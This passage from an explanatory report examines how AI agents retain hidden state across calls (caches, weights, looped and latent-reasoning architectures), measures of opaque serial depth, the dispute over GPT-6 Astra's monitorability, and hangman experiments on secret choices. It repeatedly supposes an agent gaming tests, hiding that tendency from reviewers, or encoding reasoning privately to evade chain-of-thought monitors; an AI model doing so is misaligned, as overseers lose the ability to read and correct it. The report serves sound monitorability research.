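The derivation requires that the log of the text is complete, that the cache contains nothing left over from deleted text or imported from elsewhere, and that rounding errors are negligible. Each of these conditions can fail.

A complete log contains everything that entered the model, which is more than a user normally sees. For example, settings for how the model should reason become part of the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation for its API. OpenAI's compaction hides more from the user. It replaces the model's messages, tool results and reasoning with an encrypted item, according to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a post on the company's developer forum. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If it decrypts to text, the derivation still holds for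 OpenAI, which can read the text. If it contains activations, even OpenAI would need more than a log of tokens.

A cache can also outlast the text it came from, as it does in the models that Kontonis and colleagues trained. The model writes a block of reasoning and then a summary, after which the server deletes the block along with its keys and values. The server keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. To test whether these contain more information than the summary's words, the researchers discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. Although the words stayed the same, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent. Part of the drop may have come from unfamiliar input, because the model had trained with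 the original cache.

Their second experiment gives more direct evidence. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block of reasoning and trained a small network to recover the digits from the cached keys and values of the summary that followed. The network got 65 percent of the digits right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71 percent for a larger one, although the summary's words had nothing to do with the passcode. From the next summary, which the model processed after the block was gone, the network still got 27 and 23 percent right. It got 10 percent right from a summary that came before the passcode, the same as guessing.

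An observer could recompute all of this only with a copy of the deleted block, not from the surviving text alone. Hiding the cached entries of a deleted passage is therefore not enough to remove its influence. *Memory as a cache* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary transformers, where restoring the state of a model that never read a passage requires recomputing everything after it. Anthropic's servers do recompute, because a change anywhere in the prompt invalidates the cache from that point on. When Claude Code compacts a conversation, the shorter history no longer matches the old one, so the server builds its cache from the summary. The agent in the running case thus carries no activations from the deleted conversation into the new one.

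A harness could also load a cache that another process made. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) measured how much such a cache influences the model's output. Lorup built two caches from the same tokens, one by processing them one at a time and the other in a single pass. Rounding made the caches slightly different, and the model often continued the text differently from each. Lorup then swapped the keys and values in all 48 layers without changing the tokens. In all 67 cases where the original continuations differed, the model now produced exactly the continuation that the donated cache had originally produced.

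An imported cache could therefore carry a goal that appears nowhere in the agent's text. Building caches in advance has practical benefits. *Cartridges++* (2026) studies compressed caches that a system prepares once from a document and reuses for many requests. Anthropic's API is more restrictive. It reuses a cache only for an identical prompt from the same organisation, keeps it only in working memory, and deletes it soon after it expires.

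With exact arithmetic, Lorup's two caches would have been equal. But computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the two methods add numbers in different orders. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared generation with and without a cache for three open models on school mathematics problems. With 16-bit numbers, the two versions' text always diverged at some point, even when the program took the most probable token at every step. With 32-bit numbers, the differences disappeared.

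Lorup found the same pattern on 200 difficult science questions. With 16-bit numbers, 166 continuations and 49 final answers differed, but the number of correct answers rose only from 93 to 95. With 32-bit numbers, no continuation differed. The first difference typically appeared after 88 tokens, so the 30-token test by Qasim and colleagues could easily have missed it. Anthropic states that caching has no effect on the response. This is mathematically true, but none of these experiments tested it on Claude.

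Rounding errors can change what an agent does next, but they are poorly suited to storing a goal because they do not record the agent's decisions. When Lorup built a cache twice by the same method, the copies were identical for all 200 questions. The errors thus reflect the order in which the hardware added numbers, which the model does not control.

### What lasts without any notes

A goal trained into the weights, such as a tendency to make tests pass by whatever means, persists from one step to the next without being written down. But the weights cannot store what the agent did on a particular day, so the agent cannot learn from them which tests it has already made easier to pass.

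A plan can also last if every call derives it again from the instructions and the current state of the code. A later call with the same input can derive the same plan, but the input changes as the work proceeds, so the plan survives only if recomputing it after a step gives the remaining steps. Optimal plans have this property because the steps left after the first are still optimal from the new position. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the principle of optimality in the 1950s. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose something similar on a small scale, in which models reread the goal and compare it with their progress.

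Ties can break this kind of consistency. If translating the solver's background equations first is as good as starting with its perturbation equations, Monday's call may pick one and Tuesday's the other. The tie is harmless once there is a half-finished file, because finishing that file is then the better option. It causes problems when the first day's work left no record, or when two options are so close that successive sessions keep switching between them. Even identical input doesn't guarantee an identical plan, since rounding alone changed about a quarter of the answers in Lorup's 16-bit experiment.

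The half-built program also serves as a record of progress. It counts as text memory, but it is written to be run and need not mention the agent's goal. For a robot building a wall, the wall itself would be a record of progress without any text.

From its environment alone, an agent can see the results of earlier steps but not the reasons for them. An unfinished function may be work in progress or an abandoned attempt. A solver accurate to 1 percent could have been left by an agent still aiming for 0.1 percent or by one that considered the job done. If a colleague changed the code overnight, the agent may mistake the changes for its own.

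### Why separate calls can agree

Suppose that on Tuesday the harness starts three calls in parallel, each translating one part of the program. The calls exchange no messages, but all three may use the name `hubble_rate` for the same function because they have the same weights and similar instructions. Similarly, two employees who attended the same training course may format a report the same way.

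This kind of agreement has a limit that is easy to calculate. For two calls with inputs *x* and *x*′ and independent random draws, the outputs *a* and *b* satisfy

*P*(*a*, *b* | *θ*, *x*, *x*′) = *P*(*a* | *θ*, *x*) · *P*(*b* | *θ*, *x*′)

Given the weights and inputs, the outputs of two separate calls are independent. If the inputs are the same and option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the two calls agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². When one option has a probability of 90 percent, they agree at least 81 percent of the time, but the probability that ten calls all choose that option is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If *K* options are equally likely, two calls agree with probability 1/*K*. Separate calls therefore coordinate well when a convention strongly favours one option, but badly when the choice is arbitrary.

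Differences in input reduce agreement further. If one of the three calls opens an old file that uses the name `H_of_z`, it will probably use that name too. Always taking the most probable token removes the random draws but does not guarantee identical results. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums, so a request's result may depend on who else is using the server. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) avoided this by sending requests one at a time. With the cache also off, repeated runs matched token for token. Some software makes the result independent of the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving systems have begun to adopt it.

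If the harness gives several calls the same prompt and random seed, they can make the same "random" choice, because the seed is part of their common input.

Keeping calls apart prevents them from sharing what they have learned or decided, but they can still have the same fault because they use the same weights. If the weights contain a tendency to make failing tests easier to pass, all three calls may act on it without exchanging any messages.

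### Enough for the model, misleading for the reader

So far, the text has only had to give the model what it needs for its next call. Levy and colleagues argue that explaining the model's reasoning to a person is a different job. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. Someone doing this would probably write down results they need later, leave out the mental arithmetic, and use their own abbreviations. The board would hold everything that passes from one interval to the next, but a visitor might still misunderstand it.

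A simple program illustrates both problems. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one after the first is a sum of products of the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1. A program that adds one number to the list at each step can continue from the list alone. But the list does not contain the formula, and a different program could have produced the same numbers. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which works just as well as memory but would mislead a reader who didn't know about the added 10.

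Levy and colleagues therefore describe reasoning tokens as state, meaning whatever the next computation needs to continue. Unlike a log, state can leave out most of what happened. How much it leaves out depends partly on how much the model can compute before it writes the next token.

The Catalan example shows that text can work as memory while having a private meaning, but it is not evidence that language models often use private codes. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning text left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which models gave correct answers after training on irrelevant reasoning text. They also see reason to expect ordinary language, because models learn from vast amounts of human writing and an elaborate code would go against that training or take extra computation. They leave open which tendency is stronger.

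The derivation about the cache shows that a later call has only the weights and the text, so the key to any private code must be in one of them. A careful reader can find a key in the text, and a code whose key is in the weights may fail when a different model takes over. Claude Code, for example, lets users switch models mid-session. The new model processes the whole conversation from the beginning, including the old model's notes, but it may not have learned the same private meanings. Someone who has the weights can also test a suspicious note by changing a number in it and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

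## How much hidden computation different architectures allow

The cached activations of a standard transformer hold no information beyond the weights and the text, but they can hold the results of a lot of computation. Similarly, a chess position and the rules determine the best move, but finding it can take hours. How much an agent can work out without writing it down therefore depends on how long a calculation the model can do between one token and the next.

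### Why late results have to be written down

In a transformer, information moves up from one layer to the next and forward from earlier positions to later ones. When a layer attends to an earlier position, it reads what the layers below it computed there, so a result from layer 40 is available at later positions only from layer 41 upwards. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information can return to the bottom only through the token that the decoding procedure picks, which enters the first layer at the next position.

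Suppose a 60-layer model reads the changelog on Tuesday and has worked out by layer 40 that the failed method would also fail for a second set of equations. Later positions can use this conclusion only in the remaining 20 layers. If the next part of the reasoning needs 40 layers, the model has to write the conclusion down as text first, so that later positions can use it from the first layer. Writing filler words instead would not help, because they add positions that the model can process in parallel, but every path through them still passes through at most 60 layers.

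Korbak and colleagues infer that transformers must use their chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and they add that people can normally understand what is written there. This need for working memory follows from the architecture, but further training could weaken the tendency to write readably. Even where the argument holds, a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep a short incriminating part in its activations, and some harmful actions may need very little reasoning.

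The limit applies to long derivations, not to goals as such. A trained tendency to make tests pass by any means can influence every token without any derivation. A plan to hide that tendency from reviewers over three days is much more likely to need more layers than the model has, because each step depends on the one before.

### What complexity theory adds

Theorists describe such limits with circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each perform one simple operation, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long a computation takes if all steps that can run in parallel do. One person adding 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions in a row. A large enough group could add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. Adding *n* numbers this way takes about log₂ *n* rounds.

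*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises what theorists have proved about transformers that answer without a chain of thought. If the number of layers is fixed, a shallow circuit can compute the same answer. For an input of *n* tokens, the circuit's depth is constant or grows like log *n*, depending on the assumptions.

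Most complexity theorists believe that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions have no circuits this shallow. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a POMDP in which the agent sees the full state. An ordinary computer can find the best plan in a reasonable number of steps, but a reasonable number of processors working in parallel probably couldn't find it in so few rounds.

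A chain of thought removes this limit. The model can work through a deep circuit by writing the value of each gate as a token, because each new value depends on only a few earlier ones, which attention can look up. Longer text therefore allows a longer calculation. Korbak and colleagues cite a proof that a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful.

These theorems describe how difficulty grows with problem size. They do not show that a particular model will fail at a planning problem of moderate size, and a model may recall a plan from its training instead of deriving it.

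### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified the argument by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. They treat everything the model does to answer a prompt as one large circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. They mark some points in the circuit as readable, normally the tokens, and measure the longest path that avoids them.

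Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same computation. The size restriction excludes giant lookup tables, which would make almost any function look shallow. Nobody has a practical method for finding the shallowest circuit, so the steps are counted in one particular circuit, which gives an upper bound on the depth.

Their example is a small neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

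- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, for a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a depth of 4.
- The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a depth of 3.

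The total is 9. The same method gives upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at their maximum context lengths. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, 6,206 and 8,754 for the next two, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The length of the text has little effect. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so the full context of 131,072 tokens adds only 340 steps.

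Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software to automate the counting, which gives results about 28 percent higher than their hand calculations. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, are shallower than ordinary ones. The software gave 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and was evaluated at 512 tokens. The order is reversed in Google's newer Gemma 4 family. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same software in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and got 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter ordinary model.

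### A test for what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. If the tokens in a chain of thought did not count, the longest path would run through the whole chain. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a test for this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

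1. The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Nobody has since expanded the possible outputs, for example with extra tokens that have no human meaning.
3. Nobody has changed the model to treat these outputs as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

They also exclude any point through which training sends gradients, the signals used to adjust earlier layers so that later layers perform better. Such training could shape the earlier layers' outputs into whatever is most useful to the later layers, whether or not people can understand it.

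A developer can apply this test before training a model, using only its design and the training plan. But the test does not involve reading the text itself, so if reinforcement learning turned a chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens would still count as readable. A low depth therefore guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens that started out as ordinary language, and someone still has to check whether people can understand them.

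For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

*L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the vector at each position, *S* is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from sums over the vector and over the context. For a model with 60 layers, *d* = 8,192 = 2¹³ and *S* = 131,072 = 2¹⁷, each layer contributes 4 · 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total of 60 · 86 = 5,160. Extending the context to about a million tokens would add only 180 steps, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

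This figure is not comparable with Google DeepMind's numbers, because the two measures use different gates. A gate in Redwood's version can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply a nonlinear function in one step. By this count, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490. The small example network takes one number and outputs one number, so a single gate can replace all of it, and its depth falls from 9 to 1.

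Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the count can mislead. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth mainly because each of its 61 layers repeats a simple normalisation many times, which adds 12,200 steps in total. Each normalisation works on 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly support hidden planning.

No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps by their count. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years.

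### Why notes and summaries leave the depth unchanged

By either measure, the agent that works for three days is no deeper than a single call. An opaque path ends whenever it reaches a token. Summaries, changelog entries and messages to other agents all consist of tokens, so the next call starts a new path. If the agent writes ten million tokens, it can carry out more than 50 billion sequential steps, but never more than 5,160 without producing a token. Sheffield and colleagues do not count the people and computers the agent interacts with as part of the system.

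The measure counts every token as a readable step, even a comma. A single token carries at most about 17 bits, so it may reveal almost nothing about the thousands of computational steps that produced it. The limit ensures that any result the model needs when it starts again from the bottom layer has to fit into tokens.

A model can also carry information forward without gaining computational depth. In the models that Kontonis and colleagues trained, the cache keeps some information from deleted passages. Each cache entry stays at its own layer, so later positions can use it only in the layers above, and the longest path is no longer than before. Checking only the depth would therefore miss this channel.

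### Designs that feed activations back

Several designs let a model compute for longer without producing readable text. The table compares them, using one pass through the layers as the unit.

| Design | Longest hidden computation | How long the hidden state lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | One pass per latent step | The context |
| Looped transformer | As many passes as there are loops | One token |
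| Looped transformer with a shared cache | Grows with the number of tokens | The context |
| State-space and DeltaNet layers | Somewhat more than one pass | The context |
| Latent diffusion | One pass per refinement step | One block of text |
| Stored activations | No fixed limit | Across sessions |
| Learning during use | Grows with the number of updates | The context, or across sessions if the system keeps the new weights |

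In latent reasoning, the model feeds its activations back to itself instead of words. The standard example is COCONUT, a design from Meta in which the last layer's activations become the first layer's next input, so results can return to the first layer without becoming a token. With 1,000 latent steps, the 60-layer model would have a depth of about 5.2 million.

One approach blends the vectors of all likely next words, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the mixture back into the model. Abstract chain of thought adds new tokens to the vocabulary and lets training give them whatever meaning is useful. A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text but also passes activations forward alongside it, so its visible reasoning could look normal while much of the computation happens in the activations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that people might still be able to decode latent steps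 by finding the words those steps most resemble.

Latent reasoning does not by itself let the model store a free choice. If no step in the hidden computation is random, the latent states are a fixed function of the weights and the text, even if they contain a long private derivation. They are also lost when the harness replaces the context with a written summary. If the agent in the running case reasoned this way, it would still have to write down its three secret settings on Monday to have them on Wednesday.

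### Loops and shared caches

A looped transformer (also called recurrent depth) runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Looping *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*, so 60 layers looped twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. If each loop has its own cache, later tokens can use results from the second loop only in their own second loop or after. Each new token starts again at the first layer, and the limit on depth stays the same however long the text is.

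Developers might be able to increase the number of loops after training, which they cannot do with ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes an AI-written summary of the research on this. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, used 32 loops on average in training and could run with 64. Two later models used far fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest looped model so far at 20 billion parameters. It is unclear whether many loops would be worth the extra computation in the largest commercial models.

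A looped model can save memory by reusing cache slots, but this removes the limit on depth. Suppose the model makes ten passes per token and has only five slots. The sixth pass overwrites the first pass's slot, the seventh overwrites the second's, and so on. The next token's first pass then reads the results of the previous token's sixth pass from the first slot. Later passes can develop these results further, and the sixth pass stores its own results in the first slot for the following token.

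Each token adds about five passes to this chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 passes long, even though no token received more than ten passes. The chain can't grow without the tokens, but they could be filler. Huginn's developers proposed a shared cache of this kind, and Sheffield and colleagues confirm that it makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A small number of loops is therefore reassuring only if the caches are separate.

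### Running states and diffusion

Some models replace part of their attention with a fixed-size running state that a layer updates at every token. In a classic recurrent network, each new state is a nonlinear function of the previous one, so the updates must happen in order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the depth then grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens (*L* + *T*).

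State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, also process tokens in order when they generate text, but their update is linear: *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ. Here *h*ₜ is the state, and *A*ₜ and *b*ₜ depend on the current input. Two linear updates combine into one, because

*A*₂(*A*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*A*₂*A*₁)*h* + (*A*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

Updates can therefore be merged in pairs, like the numbers in a sum, so 1,024 of them need only ten rounds. Depth is measured on the shallowest circuit that gives the same result, so the long chain of steps the hardware runs does not add to it. DeltaNet layers work similarly but need more rounds. Sheffield and colleagues find the higher depth of Kimi-K3, a recent open model with such layers, somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

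A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and improves the whole block over several steps. If only tokens pass from one step to the next, each step counts as readable under Redwood's test, although the intermediate text may look garbled. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes along a vector for each position, which blends possible words weighted by their probability.

Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma has a depth of up to 608,016 at its maximum of 48 steps, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the higher figure should typically be about a third as large.

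To test whether the vectors are readable, the researchers limited each one to its eight most probable words, or to words with a probability of at least 3 percent. Neither limit lowered the model's scores on math, science and programming tests. The remaining words were usually guesses at the final word in that position or nearby. This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not depend on hidden content in these vectors, but Engels and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to models with a different design or more reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues still count the vectors as unreadable, and expect this kind of interpretation to work less well on larger models.

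Unlike deterministic latent reasoning, diffusion involves random draws at every step, so the vectors can reflect a choice that neither the weights nor the earlier text determined. In DiffusionGemma, that choice can stay hidden only until the end of a 256-token block, when the model keeps only the words and starts the next block with new random tokens and blank vectors.

### Memories and weights that change

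A memory that stores activations would carry hidden state beyond the end of a context. A later call could load the activations, process them further and store the result for the next call. Because any stored item may be the product of a long chain of earlier ones, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit on the depth of this computation in terms of layers or context length. Agents that send each other activations instead of messages can form the same kind of chain.

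If memory could store vectors, Wednesday's session could load one from Monday that encodes the three secret settings, even though no file mentions them. Even the weakest version of the claim, that whatever persists must pass through text, would then be false. Sheffield and colleagues treat this kind of memory as a possible future development and describe the memories of today's models as text.

A system can also adjust the model's weights during a task, often many times, which is called test-time training. These adjustments can carry results from the last layers back to the first, so Sheffield and colleagues count them as hidden computation. They consider simple versions of test-time training much less worrying than latent reasoning, but are more concerned about versions in which earlier training has optimised the model to make useful changes to itself. What the model learns carries over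 to later sessions unless the system restores the old weights after the task.

The depth measure deliberately excludes ordinary retraining between tasks because retraining is not part of the model's reasoning. That makes sense for measuring computation, but it makes depth a poor measure of what the agent retains from one task to the next. If a company retrained the agent every night on the day's work, the depth would stay at 5,160, yet within days the agent could have a goal that appears in none of its notes.

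### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public issue on 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in activations instead of words.

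Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a post that the depth of the computation graph for the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred to the same post when asked for details. If the figure is right, Astra is far from the depths that latent reasoning allows and still has to write down much of its work on hard problems. Some commentators argued that looping in itself does not matter, because monitoring 32 layers looped twice should be no harder than monitoring 64 layers.

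Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of Redwood's measure, welcomed the figure but said it left three questions open. He asked whether OpenAI or its users could easily run Astra at a much higher depth, perhaps after a little more training. He also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning within a single pass or at evading monitors, and whether the new design would make it natural to greatly increase depth in future models.

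The argument about 32 and 64 layers does not answer the first or the last of these. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that a deeper ordinary model is slower and more expensive to train. A developer could train a looped model with few loops and run it with many, so developers are more likely to build a very deep looped model than an equally deep ordinary one. The piece gives three or four loops as a guess for Astra and leaves open whether hundreds would ever be practical.

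Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, objected to the whole approach. He had asked experts on circuit complexity about such arguments, and they had told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. He called a bound in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post assumes that he meant hundreds of layers, since today's models already exceed a hundred operations, and finds his conclusion plausible.

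Earlier proposals were much looser. The researcher Fabien Roger suggested that a model relies mainly on text if it can't perform more than 100,000 operations in a row without using text. Roger estimated that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model of that size could loop 250 times without using text and still qualify.

Irving is right that we can infer very little about what a model cannot do from a depth of 5,160 steps, because the known theorems establish almost nothing about circuits that deep. His objection has less force against using depth to compare designs, as Sheffield and colleagues do. A design that raises the depth from thousands of steps to millions clearly changes the limit on hidden computation, even if nobody knows what a model could plan in 5,160 steps.

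Pachocki's comparison is also incomplete. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Pachocki also does not specify whether he means the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which would be very different numbers for a looped model with a shared cache.

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Irving all co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommended that developers consider how a new architecture would affect monitoring, but they disagreed about how large a change in architecture would have to be to matter.

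Astra was harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models, but the cause is disputed. *astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, who had since joined OpenAI, as attributing the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

Pachocki had promised to share more about the architecture. On 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as only "reportedly" looped, citing the original article. Answering Greenblatt's questions about the number of loops requires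 information that OpenAI holds, but outsiders can test how much a model works out without writing anything down.

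## Experiments on keeping a choice that was never written down

Hangman is a simple way to test whether a model can keep something in mind without writing it down. The host thinks of a word and shows a row of blanks, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tried this with three commercial chatbots in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 first chose the word GALAXY, according to the reasoning summary it shows users, and drew six blanks. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the summary for that turn gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A.

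### The hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues trace this failure to the chat interface, which discards the model's reasoning after each turn. Their argument uses three definitions:

- A public-only agent draws its reply *y*ₜ from *π*(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the player's latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything the two sides have said before it.
- An agent has hidden-state consistency if, for some fixed secret *s*, each of its replies is the one that the rules of the game require for *s*.
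- An agent has public underdetermination if the conversation always leaves at least one other secret possible, until the rules themselves settle the matter.

The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both properties. The proof needs only two candidate words:

1. Suppose the board shows _ABLE and the player has not yet tried C or T. CABLE and TABLE both fit everything said so far.
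2. The player guesses T. If the secret is TABLE, the host must put a T in the first blank. If it is CABLE, the host must answer that there is no T.
3. The agent's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases. It therefore says yes with the same probability *p* whichever word is the secret.
4. TABLE requires *p* = 1 and CABLE requires *p* = 0, so the agent fails for at least one of the two words.

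Randomising does not help, because a random draw made now has no connection to a word picked earlier. The host faces the same problem as the memoryless agent at the corridor's junction.

### An agent that always picks the same word

Step 4 shows that the agent fails for one of the two words, but the definition of consistency requires only *some* fixed secret. An agent whose weights make it play TABLE in every game is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as worded. It has hidden-state consistency because it always says yes to T and all its other replies fit TABLE too. It also has public underdetermination because a player looking at _ABLE cannot rule out CABLE. Yet it sees only the conversation and never writes its word down.

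The proof works for an agent that must be able to play any word, or that chooses freely in each game. More precisely, the weights and the conversation must not already determine the word. This excludes an agent that always plays the same word. It also excludes one that computes its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule, since that agent could play many different words without storing any of them.

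Baldelli and colleagues come close to discussing such agents in an appendix, where they report that models favour certain words. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, strongly preferred "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS model preferred "python". They add that a model with a fixed prompt and no random sampling would always choose the same word. To play the game, though, an agent with a favourite word must still use it in every reply. Without any private memory, GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12 percent of the hangman tests described below.

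Training can produce an agent that uses the same secret word throughout. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of a small Google model to give hints about a secret word, with a different word for each version. The training conversations contained hints, but neither they nor the prompt contained the word. No version revealed its word when the researchers asked for it. For 95 percent of the versions, though, another model that read only the hints guessed the word in at least one of ten attempts.

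The word also leaves traces in the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes testing twelve models of this kind with a tool that translates activations into text. The secret word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts, but the tool could find it in activations from the user's question, before the model had written any hint.

A goal from training resembles the constant word, so the hangman theorem gives no reason to expect it in the agent's notes. A goal the agent picks partway through a task from several equally attractive ones is more like a free choice, and a later session can pursue it reliably only if some text indicates it. Many cases lie in between, such as a goal the model adopts because of something it reads. A later session that reads the same thing may adopt the goal again.

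### The forking experiment

Baldelli and colleagues split conversations into parallel branches to test whether agents stick to a secret choice. In one task the agent hosted hangman, and in the other it played a patient with a hidden illness. A simple program played the guesser or the medical trainee who asked about symptoms. Medical students can practise diagnosis on such a simulated patient, but the exercise doesn't work if the illness changes halfway through.

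After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the agent to reveal its secret. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all of them fitted the conversation so far. An agent passed if it said yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four. It also failed if it had given the secret away earlier.

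The experiment used four open models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, with 50 conversations for each combination of agent, model and task. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed. The retrieval column shows the best of four systems that store parts of a conversation and look them up later.

| Task and model | No private memory | Best retrieval memory | All reasoning kept | Private notepad |
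|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 56 |

Models without private memory passed between 2 and 26 percent of the time. Retrieval adds little in hangman because the secret was never in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval systems do no better than plain models, but in the diagnosis test one of these systems, Mem0, raised GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate from 26 to 50 percent. GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured one illness, sarcoidosis, so some of its passes may have come from choosing sarcoidosis again.

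Agents failed in four ways. Some said yes to several candidates, which was the most common failure for GPT-OSS 120B in hangman. Some denied the secret they had revealed and confirmed a different one. Some denied all five candidates, as both OpenAI models often did in the diagnosis task. Others gave the secret away during the conversation.

This last failure explains much of the poor result for Qwen3 32B in the diagnosis task, where no method got it above 20 percent. The model tended to name the illness openly, and a private notepad doesn't help if the agent reveals what it is supposed to keep secret. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and transparency causes this, but they did not test it.

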